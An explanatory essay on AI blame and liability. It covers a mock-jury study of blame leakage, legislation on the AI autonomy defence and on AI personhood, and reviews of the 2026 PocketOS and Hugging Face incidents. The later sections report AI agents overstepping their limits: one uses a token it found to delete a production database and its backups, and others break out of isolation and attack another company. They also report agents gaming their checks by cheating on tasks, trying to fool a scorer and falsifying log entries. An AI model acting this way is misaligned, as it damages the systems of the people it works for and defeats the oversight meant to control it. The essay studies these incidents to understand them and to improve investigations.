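Of the 190 participants who passed comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. Counting each story separately, participants gave it some fault in 97 of the 389 valid verdicts. They blamed the AI far more often when it had clearly contributed to the loss. Its role was less clear in the kidnapping story, where nobody could tell whether GenAIZ had made the scammer's recording, and in the weight-loss story, where the victim's doctor testified that GenAIZ's diet was safe.

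Participants' written reasons were mostly about what the AI did or who controlled it. One gave it 65 per cent of the fault for the data loss because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it only 20 per cent for the leaked novel, saying the deployer should have taught it better.

At the end of the study, participants rated the agency and experience of the AI systems they use in daily life. These ratings correlated only weakly with the fault they had assigned to GenAIZ, at 0.12 for agency (95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 for experience (−0.04 to 0.26). Motivated blame and the simpler idea that seeing a mind leads to blame both predict a positive correlation. The results make a strong link unlikely between people's general view of AI and the legal fault they assign to it, whichever influences the other.

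The study provides much weaker evidence about motivated blame itself. Participants who were angry with GenAIZ had a reason to exaggerate GenAIZ's mind, but not the mind of the chatbot they use at work, and nobody rated GenAIZ. Participants also answered the questions after learning that an AI can't bear fault, when seeing a mind in it would no longer have helped them blame it. The legal definition of fault may have mattered too, because it required participants to consider what a reasonable observer could foresee, not what each party knew, so those who followed it closely had little need to think about minds.

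The path model of blame did better. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each person or company had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. In the second phase, when more of these judgements went against one party than another, participants gave that party at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons. Randomly shuffling the shares of fault would have produced 58 per cent. But participants had just answered those questions with the help of one-line descriptions that revealed the answers, so the study may have prompted them to reason this way.

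### Where did the AI's share go?

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that shifts from the AI to the victim or user, and not to the deployer. Their two measures of it give very different results.

Let V, D and U be the percentages of fault given to the victim, deployer and user, with the subscript 1 for the first phase and 2 for the second, and let A be the AI's share in the first phase. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the whole of A, so anything the victim and user gain between them is leakage:

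absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁)

The proportional measure assumes that the other three should keep the same relative shares, scaled up to fill the gap. With the AI gone, a victim who had V₁ should have 100V₁ / (100 − A), and only a gain beyond that is leakage:

proportional leakage = [V₂ − 100V₁ / (100 − A)] + [U₂ − 100U₁ / (100 − A)]

In the first phase, three participants divided fault for the leaked manuscript identically, assigning 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Their judgments later diverged.

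| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 gave the AI's 15 points to the deployer. P099 spread them in proportion to the other parties' shares, which counts as leakage on the absolute measure but not on the proportional one. P033 gave the victim 15 more points and the user 10 more, so the absolute leakage is 25 points. That is more than the AI's original 15 because P033 also cut the deployer's share from 40 to 30 per cent. Scaling up the original shares would have given the victim 10 / 0.85, or 11.8 per cent, and the user 35 / 0.85, or 41.2 per cent. P033 gave them 25 and 45 per cent, which are 13.2 and 3.8 points higher, so the proportional leakage is about 17.1 points.

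Nguyen and colleagues allowed for rounding by ignoring gains of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever was larger. By the absolute measure, fault shifted in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73 per cent): to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it shifted in 26 of 95 (27 per cent): to the victim alone in 10, to the user alone in 13 and to both in 3. The proportional measure excludes two verdicts that had given the AI all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up.

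The 73 per cent figure depends on the view that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does. Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to that view, but the law already treats employers this way. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury gave 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer, and the court added the two together. The experiment's participants did not know this rule. Going by the percentages in the table of stories, about 25 of the 97 verdicts came from the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, where Z Inc. had done nothing to cause the harm. A participant who blamed the AI in those stories had little reason to assign the AI's share of the fault to the company.

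The proportional figure is therefore better evidence that something goes wrong when jurors can no longer blame the AI. The effect is small across the whole experiment, since 26 verdicts are about 7 per cent of the valid ones, and only 13 of the 26 raised the victim's share. Some of these participants may have changed their minds on a second reading. No comparison group could still blame the AI in the second phase, so the experiment can't show how much people revise their verdicts anyway.

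### How percentages become money

How much a leak costs the victim depends on rules that vary by U.S. state. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the compensation by the victim's share of fault. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. If P033 had passed the AI's share to the deployer, as P167 did, the victim could have recovered $55,000 from Z Inc. and $35,000 from the editor. Under P033's actual verdict, the victim can recover $30,000 from Z Inc. and $45,000 from the editor. If the editor has no money, the victim gets $30,000 under the actual verdict, compared with $55,000 if the AI's share had passed to the deployer.

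Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who bears some fault. Z Inc. would owe up to $90,000 under P167's verdict and $75,000 under P033's, whatever the editor could afford. The rule protects victims when fault is shifted to the user, but not when it is shifted to the victims themselves. Nguyen and colleagues propose it for cases where both the deployer and the user of a generative AI were careless. They accept that it could be hard on small companies, since a deployer with a small share of the fault could have to pay nearly the whole award.

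Sympathetic jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The third phase tested this with four rules under which one percentage point of fault can change the award completely. Two were joint and several liability and contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault gets nothing. The other two had thresholds at about half of the fault. A live calculator showed participants the financial result of each percentage they entered.

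Participants moved across a cliff in only 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9 per cent), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 per cent) among participants who had learned only rules without cliffs. None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself. After combining all four and adjusting for where participants started, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that a cliff made a verdict on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

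The participants who did cross the threshold gave explanations that resemble what Alicke calls blame validation, in which people adjust the facts to suit the judgment they favour. One lowered the victim's share from 20 per cent to zero after deciding that the victim couldn't have foreseen the harm. Another raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 per cent, exactly the figure needed, by assuming an assurance about data safety that wasn't in the story. A third lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent and repeated the same reasons as before, and none of them mentioned the money.

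A motive can change what jurors find to be the facts, but in this experiment it rarely did. The design may have hidden some of the effect. The survey reminded participants of their earlier answers, which encouraged them to be consistent, and many had assigned fault too far from the thresholds where a small change would greatly affect what the victim recovered. Only 23 per cent of the verdicts used to test contributory negligence had given the victim a small share of fault that a sympathetic juror might remove. The motive was sympathy for the victim or a wish to make a company pay, and participants could act on either without seeing a mind in anything.

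### What would real jurors do?

The experiment shows that many educated Americans will assign legal fault to an AI if the form lists it, and that a minority of them, when they then have to move that fault, shift more than the expected proportion to the victim or user. The claim that real victims will lose money this way is a prediction. Real verdict forms don't list the AI, so real jurors never assign it a number and then have to move it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a real verdict whether the jurors blamed the AI, or where that blame went.

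Real jurors also hear lawyers argue for days about what each party should have done, while the participants read a line of text about it. Jurors must then agree with each other. If a quarter of jurors would blame the AI, a jury of 12 would have about three of them, who might persuade the other nine or be persuaded by them. The participants didn't deliberate, so the experiment can't show which is more likely.

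Research on actual juries gives mixed hints. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, which would tend to keep fault with the deployer. The same jurors were suspicious of people who claimed to have been injured, which would tend to shift fault to the victim. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study in which juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 per cent in states where that would cancel the compensation. The states may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that real jurors may respond more to such a cutoff than the mock jurors did.

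A more realistic experiment would leave the AI off the form from the start. Some mock jurors would read that an AI agent had deleted the files, and others would read that an employee of Z Inc. had deleted them after the same request. If jurors gave the victim a larger share of the fault in the AI version, that would be direct evidence that blaming a machine costs victims money.

### Can a company argue that the AI acted by itself?

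A company could try to use the AI's apparent independence as a defence. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death, relying on incorrect fare information from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

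In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. According to the passage of the decision quoted by Low (2024), the tribunal said this amounted "in effect" to treating the chatbot as a separate entity, and called the suggestion remarkable. It held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. People often cite the case as though the airline itself had claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The legal scholar Hedley (2024) described it at the time as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, so it is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as a precedent against it.

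California has since banned the argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. They may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *California AB 316*, adds that they can point to the fault of other people or companies.

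Suppose the wholesaler sued the agent's developer in California. AB 316 would bar the developer from arguing that the agent alone was to blame, but the developer could still argue that the wholesaler should have kept a backup, or that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. The foreseeability argument is close to the one the statute bans, and courts will have to decide how they differ. The statute also makes roughly the same change that Nguyen and colleagues made between their first two phases, by removing the AI from those who can be held at fault without settling who gets its share. It therefore won't prevent blame leakage if that happens in real trials.

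Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. Its rules on dividing fault apply only to unlawful discrimination. If someone sues over discrimination in such a decision, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. This rule does not shift liability to the person suing unless existing law already allows it. Using an automated system is not a defence. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or advertised, and a contract cannot make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

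For the cases it covers, this rule leaves much less room for leakage, since the AI isn't on the list and the victim normally isn't either. It wouldn't help the wholesaler, whose agent deleted files but made no decision about anyone. The rule applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that Colorado passed it in May 2026 to replace a stricter act, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has since proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the narrower version.

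The European Union has avoided much of the problem through strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the new Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including AI, by treating it as a product. The directive covers products released from 9 December 2026. A company that says "the AI did it by itself" is denying carelessness, which the victim doesn't have to allege. The dispute is instead about whether the product was defective, and a system's tendency to behave unexpectedly may hurt the company's case. When several businesses in the supply chain are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so the victim doesn't lose out if a court misjudges how to split the fault between them. No American state has a strict liability rule for AI products.

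### "Tools" that nobody told what to do

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has rejected the autonomy defence without any new law. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that at an event on 25 September 2026 Ferguson criticised humanlike language about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that when someone "tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), he refuses to treat software as responsible just because a business has given it the power to act. The commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, similarly objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound like a disobedient employee.

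Ferguson may be right about what companies are trying to do, but in the experiments humanlike descriptions did not clearly reduce blame for the company. His comparison fits the version of Carro and Lagnado's story in which Henry Brown tells the AI to hack a bank. It fits the wholesaler's case less well, because the employee asked only for more space and the agent deleted the records without being told to. A court could still hold a company liable for supervising the agent badly or selling a defective product, but not on the ground that the tool had done as it was told.

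The gap matters most where the law requires intention. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Ohm agreed that agents don't act independently of the companies that create them. But the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. A company can deploy an agent without intending any break-in, and in law the agent has no intentions of its own. Treating the agent as only a tool therefore helps the company here, because then nobody intended the hack.

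Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House says it prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act without instructions. Stan (2026) found the same uncertainty two months earlier in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026, so courts may soon have to settle some of this uncertainty.

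### Should an AI system have any legal status?

Some state legislators want to prevent AI systems from ever becoming legal persons. By June 2026, at least nine states had passed laws or introduced bills that deny AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024. Oklahoma's House had passed a bill 94 to 2, and bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

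The Ohio bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, running a business, owning property or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). It would also require developers to prioritize safety, and it addresses users' liability. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to the legislation tracker Ungovr. Missouri's version is titled the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1769*). Such bills also reflect concerns other than liability. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and mentioned people who try to marry AI companions (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood*).

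Whether a system can feel is a separate question from whether it can be a party to a lawsuit. A corporation, for example, is a legal person but feels nothing. *Ohio House Bill 469*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found no precedent on legal personhood that depended on consciousness, and concluded that the drafters wrote the language about consciousness specifically for the bill. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws are premature because research on AI cognition is still developing, and that they provide no way to reopen the question. This objection applies to the laws' declarations about consciousness, but has less force against a rule that an AI can't be made to pay damages.

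The bans would do very little about scapegoating. AI systems already lack legal personhood in the United States, and the mock jurors shifted blame to victims and users after reading this. Declaring that AI isn't sentient wouldn't stop people from blaming it either, since many people want to punish machines that they think are unaware of their actions.

The argument for giving AI agents a limited legal status relies on a comparison with corporations. If the law can treat a company as a person so that it can own assets and pay debts, it could treat an AI agent as one for the same narrow purpose, without any claim about its mind. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The law could require whoever deploys an agent to register it and provide it with insurance. A victim could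 then claim from that insurance without first proving which of the developer, deployer and user had been careless, which would help most when none of them had been. Legal status would also let jurors who blame the AI formally assign it a share of the fault. In P033's case, the victim's share would then have stayed at 10 per cent.

The usual objection to making an AI agent itself liable is that this would shield companies. A business could run its riskiest work through an agent with few assets, much as some businesses use a subsidiary, so that the agent would be liable for any harm. A victim who won in court would collect very little, and the company would have less reason to be careful. Nguyen and colleagues make the related point that companies shouldn't be able to escape liability by replacing an employee with an AI and then citing the AI's autonomy.

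Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether the agent's liability replaces the company's or adds to it. An employee is a legal person too, and the employer still pays for the employee's mistakes. If the agent's liability only added to the company's, the company would not escape liability, but there would also be less need to make the agent a legal person. Strict liability for deployers, with compulsory insurance, could compensate the same victims without doing so. The remaining case would be an agent whose deployer nobody can find, but such an agent is unlikely to have insurance.

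A more modest reform would put the AI on the verdict form and add its share of fault to the deployer's, as the Pennsylvania court did with the employee's. Jurors could then blame the machine without reducing the victim's compensation. But the deployer might pay for fault that jurors never meant to give it. The participant who gave GenAIZ 65 per cent of the fault for the data loss also wrote that Z Inc. deserved no separate blame, because it wasn't directly involved in the deletion. Under this rule, Z Inc. would still have to pay for that 65 per cent.

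## How can blaming the system distort incident investigations and oversight?

People investigate an incident mainly to stop it from happening again, so they need to find every cause that someone could change. People who want someone to blame can stop looking once they have a culprit. If the culprit seems to be an AI system, they may never examine the permissions, testing decisions and commercial pressures that allowed it to do harm.

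Companies, outsiders and critics disagreed about the causes of two incidents in 2026, a deleted database at PocketOS and a break-in at Hugging Face. No experiment has yet linked either incident to the wish to blame. People had other reasons to focus on the AI agents, such as legal self-interest and the agents' startling behavior.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In late April it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Brinsa, the agent was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. This deleted both the live database and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require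 confirmation.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, opens *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by blaming Cursor's agent, Railway's programming interface and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it", but does not include PocketOS in that list. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly attributes the data loss to the decision to give an agent access to the live system.

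But PocketOS may never have made that decision. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the company hadn't realised the token allowed this kind of access. If so, its mistake was leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it. This matters for prevention because a company can reverse a bad decision once it knows about it, but can only catch such an oversight by checking what its tokens allow.

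The agent also wrote what many people called a confession, stating that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. When someone asks a language model why it did something, it writes a plausible answer, which may not describe what produced the action, but a list of broken rules can still make the agent look like a wrongdoer who knew better.

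### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

In a technical report published in August, OpenAI attributes this to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

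OpenAI also found causes in its own training. One agent, for example, had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training process rewarded it. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

The word "unexpected" is hard to accept given OpenAI's own chronology. Staff had seen signs of trouble since May, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

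| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and resumed testing on 7 July |
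| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence that the agents had been involved in the Hugging Face break-in | Stopped the tests |

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They joined mostly to find out how the test was scored and because they tended to help other agents.

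California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It blames OpenAI for testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also blames a company culture that puts growth and speed before safety, and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

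OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This argument may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to call the behaviour unexpected.

"Entirely foreseeable" probably goes too far in the other direction. The complaint presents one side's case and was written with hindsight. In May, OpenAI could have expected its agents to cheat and misuse internal tools, but not necessarily that hundreds of them would attack another company together. The argument that the attack was foreseeable is much stronger by 5 July, because staff knew by then that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later.

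### When the inquiry stops at what the system "decided"

An agent's log is often the first evidence investigators get. It contains the command that did the damage and sometimes a reason for it. Investigators can trace the loss to the command and the command to the agent's reasoning, then conclude that the agent decided to do it. That explanation sounds complete, and people often stop at the decision when they explain human acts too. But an agent's decision also has causes that other people control, such as its training, its instructions and the access tokens it can use.

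*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database and goes no further. That explanation is meant to justify classifying the event as an AI incident, not to investigate it. But a researcher who used it to compile a list of causes would miss the token and the lack of a confirmation step.

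Investigators can avoid this by asking, for each possible cause, whether the loss would have happened without it. PocketOS would probably have kept its data if the token hadn't allowed deletions, if Railway had asked someone to confirm, or if the agent had asked before acting. With separate backups, it would have recovered sooner. The agent's decision was therefore one of the causes, but PocketOS had much less control over it than over the token. As Brinsa points out, PocketOS's written rules prohibited the deletion, but the agent's access allowed it.

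In the Hugging Face case, the limits on the outside investigation had a similar effect. METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, covering what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether the test had contributed. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI had responded. METR is open about these limits, but they mean that the most detailed independent account describes the agents far more fully than it describes the company.

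OpenAI had asked METR to add the question about the test. METR answered that impossible tasks drive agents to look widely for ways to cheat. This is an important cause outside the agents, but it points first to the test's designers, who hadn't meant to include impossible tasks. OpenAI chose to run the test and let some agents work for days. Its own data show that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work.

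### When the remedy falls on one model

If investigators conclude that a model made a bad decision, the obvious remedy is to retrain it, replace it or shut it down. The next model then gets the same token and the same impossible tasks, and its developer trains it with the same rewards.

An incident at OpenAI on 19 July shows the risk. Agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service. Shutting down only the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have prevented this. That model ran about 95 per cent of the agents involved, but this doesn't show that the model was more prone to attack than others, because its share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

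OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that giving models the software and instructions from its commercial coding product could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This is better evidence about causes than anything in the agents' logs, because OpenAI changed the conditions and observed the result. It suggests that the choice to test the models with sparse instructions made a very large difference, although OpenAI ran the experiments itself and has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

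Neither company's remedy was limited to a model. Railway recovered the data and added a delay to deletions, according to Particle.news. The delay should protect customers if any agent or employee makes the same mistake. OpenAI shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it, but it also promised tighter network controls, closer monitoring, changes to training and clearer rules for responding to incidents. These four areas cover most of the causes OpenAI had named, but they don't include the pressure to develop models quickly, which California considers a root cause.

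Shutting down a model can also make an incident harder to investigate. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access, so METR couldn't question it or run new experiments on it. OpenAI had a good reason to contain a model that had just helped attack another company. But investigators who can't rerun a model under different conditions have to infer the causes of its behaviour from existing records.

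### When a nearby employee takes the blame

Blame can also pass from the system to the human operator closest to it, even one who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisations behind it.

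One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They put the aircraft into a stall from which it never recovered. Public attention focused on their errors. Elish argues that automation contributed to those errors because it left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency. The pilots did make serious mistakes, but a person in a moral crumple zone can be at fault and still get more of the blame than their control over events would justify.

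This could happen with AI agents when a company names an employee as an agent's owner to show that someone is accountable for it. The employee approves the agent's use but can't inspect its model, change its permissions or easily stop it. After an accident, the employee's name is the easiest one for a manager, court or journalist to find. In experiments, people held a bank employee more responsible for a mistake when the employee's teammate was an AI, which suggests that observers may be too ready to accept blaming the employee.

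SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes Lee, Mutlu and Lee's interviews with 16 American workers in health care, finance and management. In some jobs, the AI made the important decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. One worker said that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The study shows that some workers already have to answer to customers for decisions they don't control, but not that they get blamed after accidents. The researchers chose the 16 as contrasting cases, not as a representative sample.

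At OpenAI, the most obvious candidates for blame are the on-call staff who let the test continue in June. OpenAI's report identifies them only by their role. Their decision turned out badly, but the company has since said that it needs clearer rules about when to escalate such cases and who may stop a test. An inquiry that blamed only the on-call staff, or only the agents, would miss the lack of clear rules.

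### When an account of the system's motives is necessary

Investigators should still be able to describe what an AI system was trying to do, because sometimes they can't choose the right remedy without knowing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a model that takes a harmful action. If the model was just confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately working against its users, it would find a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

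OpenAI and METR, for example, give different motives for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so they thought they needed a way to make the answers look honestly earned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their answers.

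If METR is right, hiding the solutions more carefully wouldn't have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. Removing the impossible tasks or telling the agents how the test was really scored might have. METR also found that when agents tampered with their records, the reasoning it saw was about fooling the scorer, not people. That is still serious, but agents trying to hide from their human overseers would need a different response.

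According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to routinely investigate the worst incidents by asking both what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. The second question helps prevent an explanation of the agents' motives from becoming an excuse for the company. Saying that the agents wanted to fool the scorer explains part of what happened, but it doesn't clear OpenAI of fault. For that, OpenAI would have to show that it could not reasonably have anticipated or prevented the attack.

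The same description can also count against the developer. California's attorney general says that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them, and uses this to argue that the company should have been more careful. The argument depends on what OpenAI knew at the time, and the company discovered some of this behaviour only when it reviewed its training records after the incident. Laws such as California's ban on the autonomy defence don't prevent anyone from describing an agent's motives.

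### Are these descriptions accurate?

In the Hugging Face case, some talk of intention seems accurate, at least in the sense of agency. The agents made plans that lasted for days, assigned each other work and changed course when they learned something new. One agent that coordinated many others hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its task, and sent other agents to check. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, though its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time. Saying that an agent had a goal and gave up on one way of reaching it usefully describes this behaviour without implying that the agent felt anything.

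The agents didn't all behave alike. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that one recognised the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. OpenAI had told its agents to use only one specified method, and they put enormous effort into getting around that restriction. This counts against a claim by Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, who according to Brinsa said that when companies have claimed an AI system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done as it was told.

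The evidence of intention is weaker for the PocketOS agent. It meant to delete a storage volume, but by its own account it had guessed about what it was deleting. Saying that it "decided to destroy the company's data" credits it with an intention that the evidence doesn't support.

The evidence about the OpenAI agents' motives also has limits, so METR's account of why they acted is less secure than its account of what they did. METR had so much material that it relied heavily on AI to analyse it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and worries that the resulting account may be too charitable to them. About 7 per cent of the agents' records also contained small falsified entries.

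If people saw more agency in OpenAI's agents after reading about the attack, they might just have learned what the agents could do, so the change wouldn't be evidence of motivated blame.

### Reporting without blame

Aviation deals with the conflict between blame and learning by separating them. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an air accident investigation and leave fault to other proceedings. In the United States, courts can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about cause in lawsuits for damages. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations that they report promptly. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so people can still be held accountable for those.

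It is hard to say how many accidents such systems have prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons at once. The evidence that fear of blame leads people to hide errors is better. When Amy Edmondson studied eight hospital units in the 1990s, the units with more open and supportive managers recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. The study was small and correlational, but it gives a reason not to judge AI companies by the number of incidents they disclose.

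There are already signs of the same problem in AI. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. Some LessWrong commenters said the report therefore wasn't truly independent, and called for the kind of access that air accident investigators have. In METR's defence, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it much more data when the first set proved incomplete.

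Legal pressure hasn't solved the problem. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Companies have good reason to share as little as they can when they face a lawsuit, but without any pressure they can decide for themselves what outsiders may investigate. The aviation model avoids some of this by giving investigators legal powers while keeping their conclusions out of damages claims. An AI version would need to protect employees and companies that report problems, but not from liability for the harm itself. Removing blame from the agent wouldn't encourage reporting, since the agent doesn't decide whether to report.

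### A named owner for every agent

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 72 per cent of the 29 who responded agreed or strongly agreed, 17 per cent disagreed and 10 per cent were neutral. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar on the panel, warned that saying agents "decide" makes it easier for companies and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that such governance doesn't necessarily fail.

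The result reflects the opinions of about 21 experts and doesn't measure what happens in companies that govern agents in different ways. The statement is also ambiguous about autonomy. Chesterman distinguishes the engineering sense of the word from the moral or legal sense, and an overseer could reasonably accept that agents are autonomous only in the engineering sense. A security team that didn't treat OpenAI's agents as able to make their own plans would have prepared for the wrong threat.

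The article about the panel recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision. It also recommends governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations conflict in practice, because putting a name on a form is much easier than sharing responsibility among several organisations.

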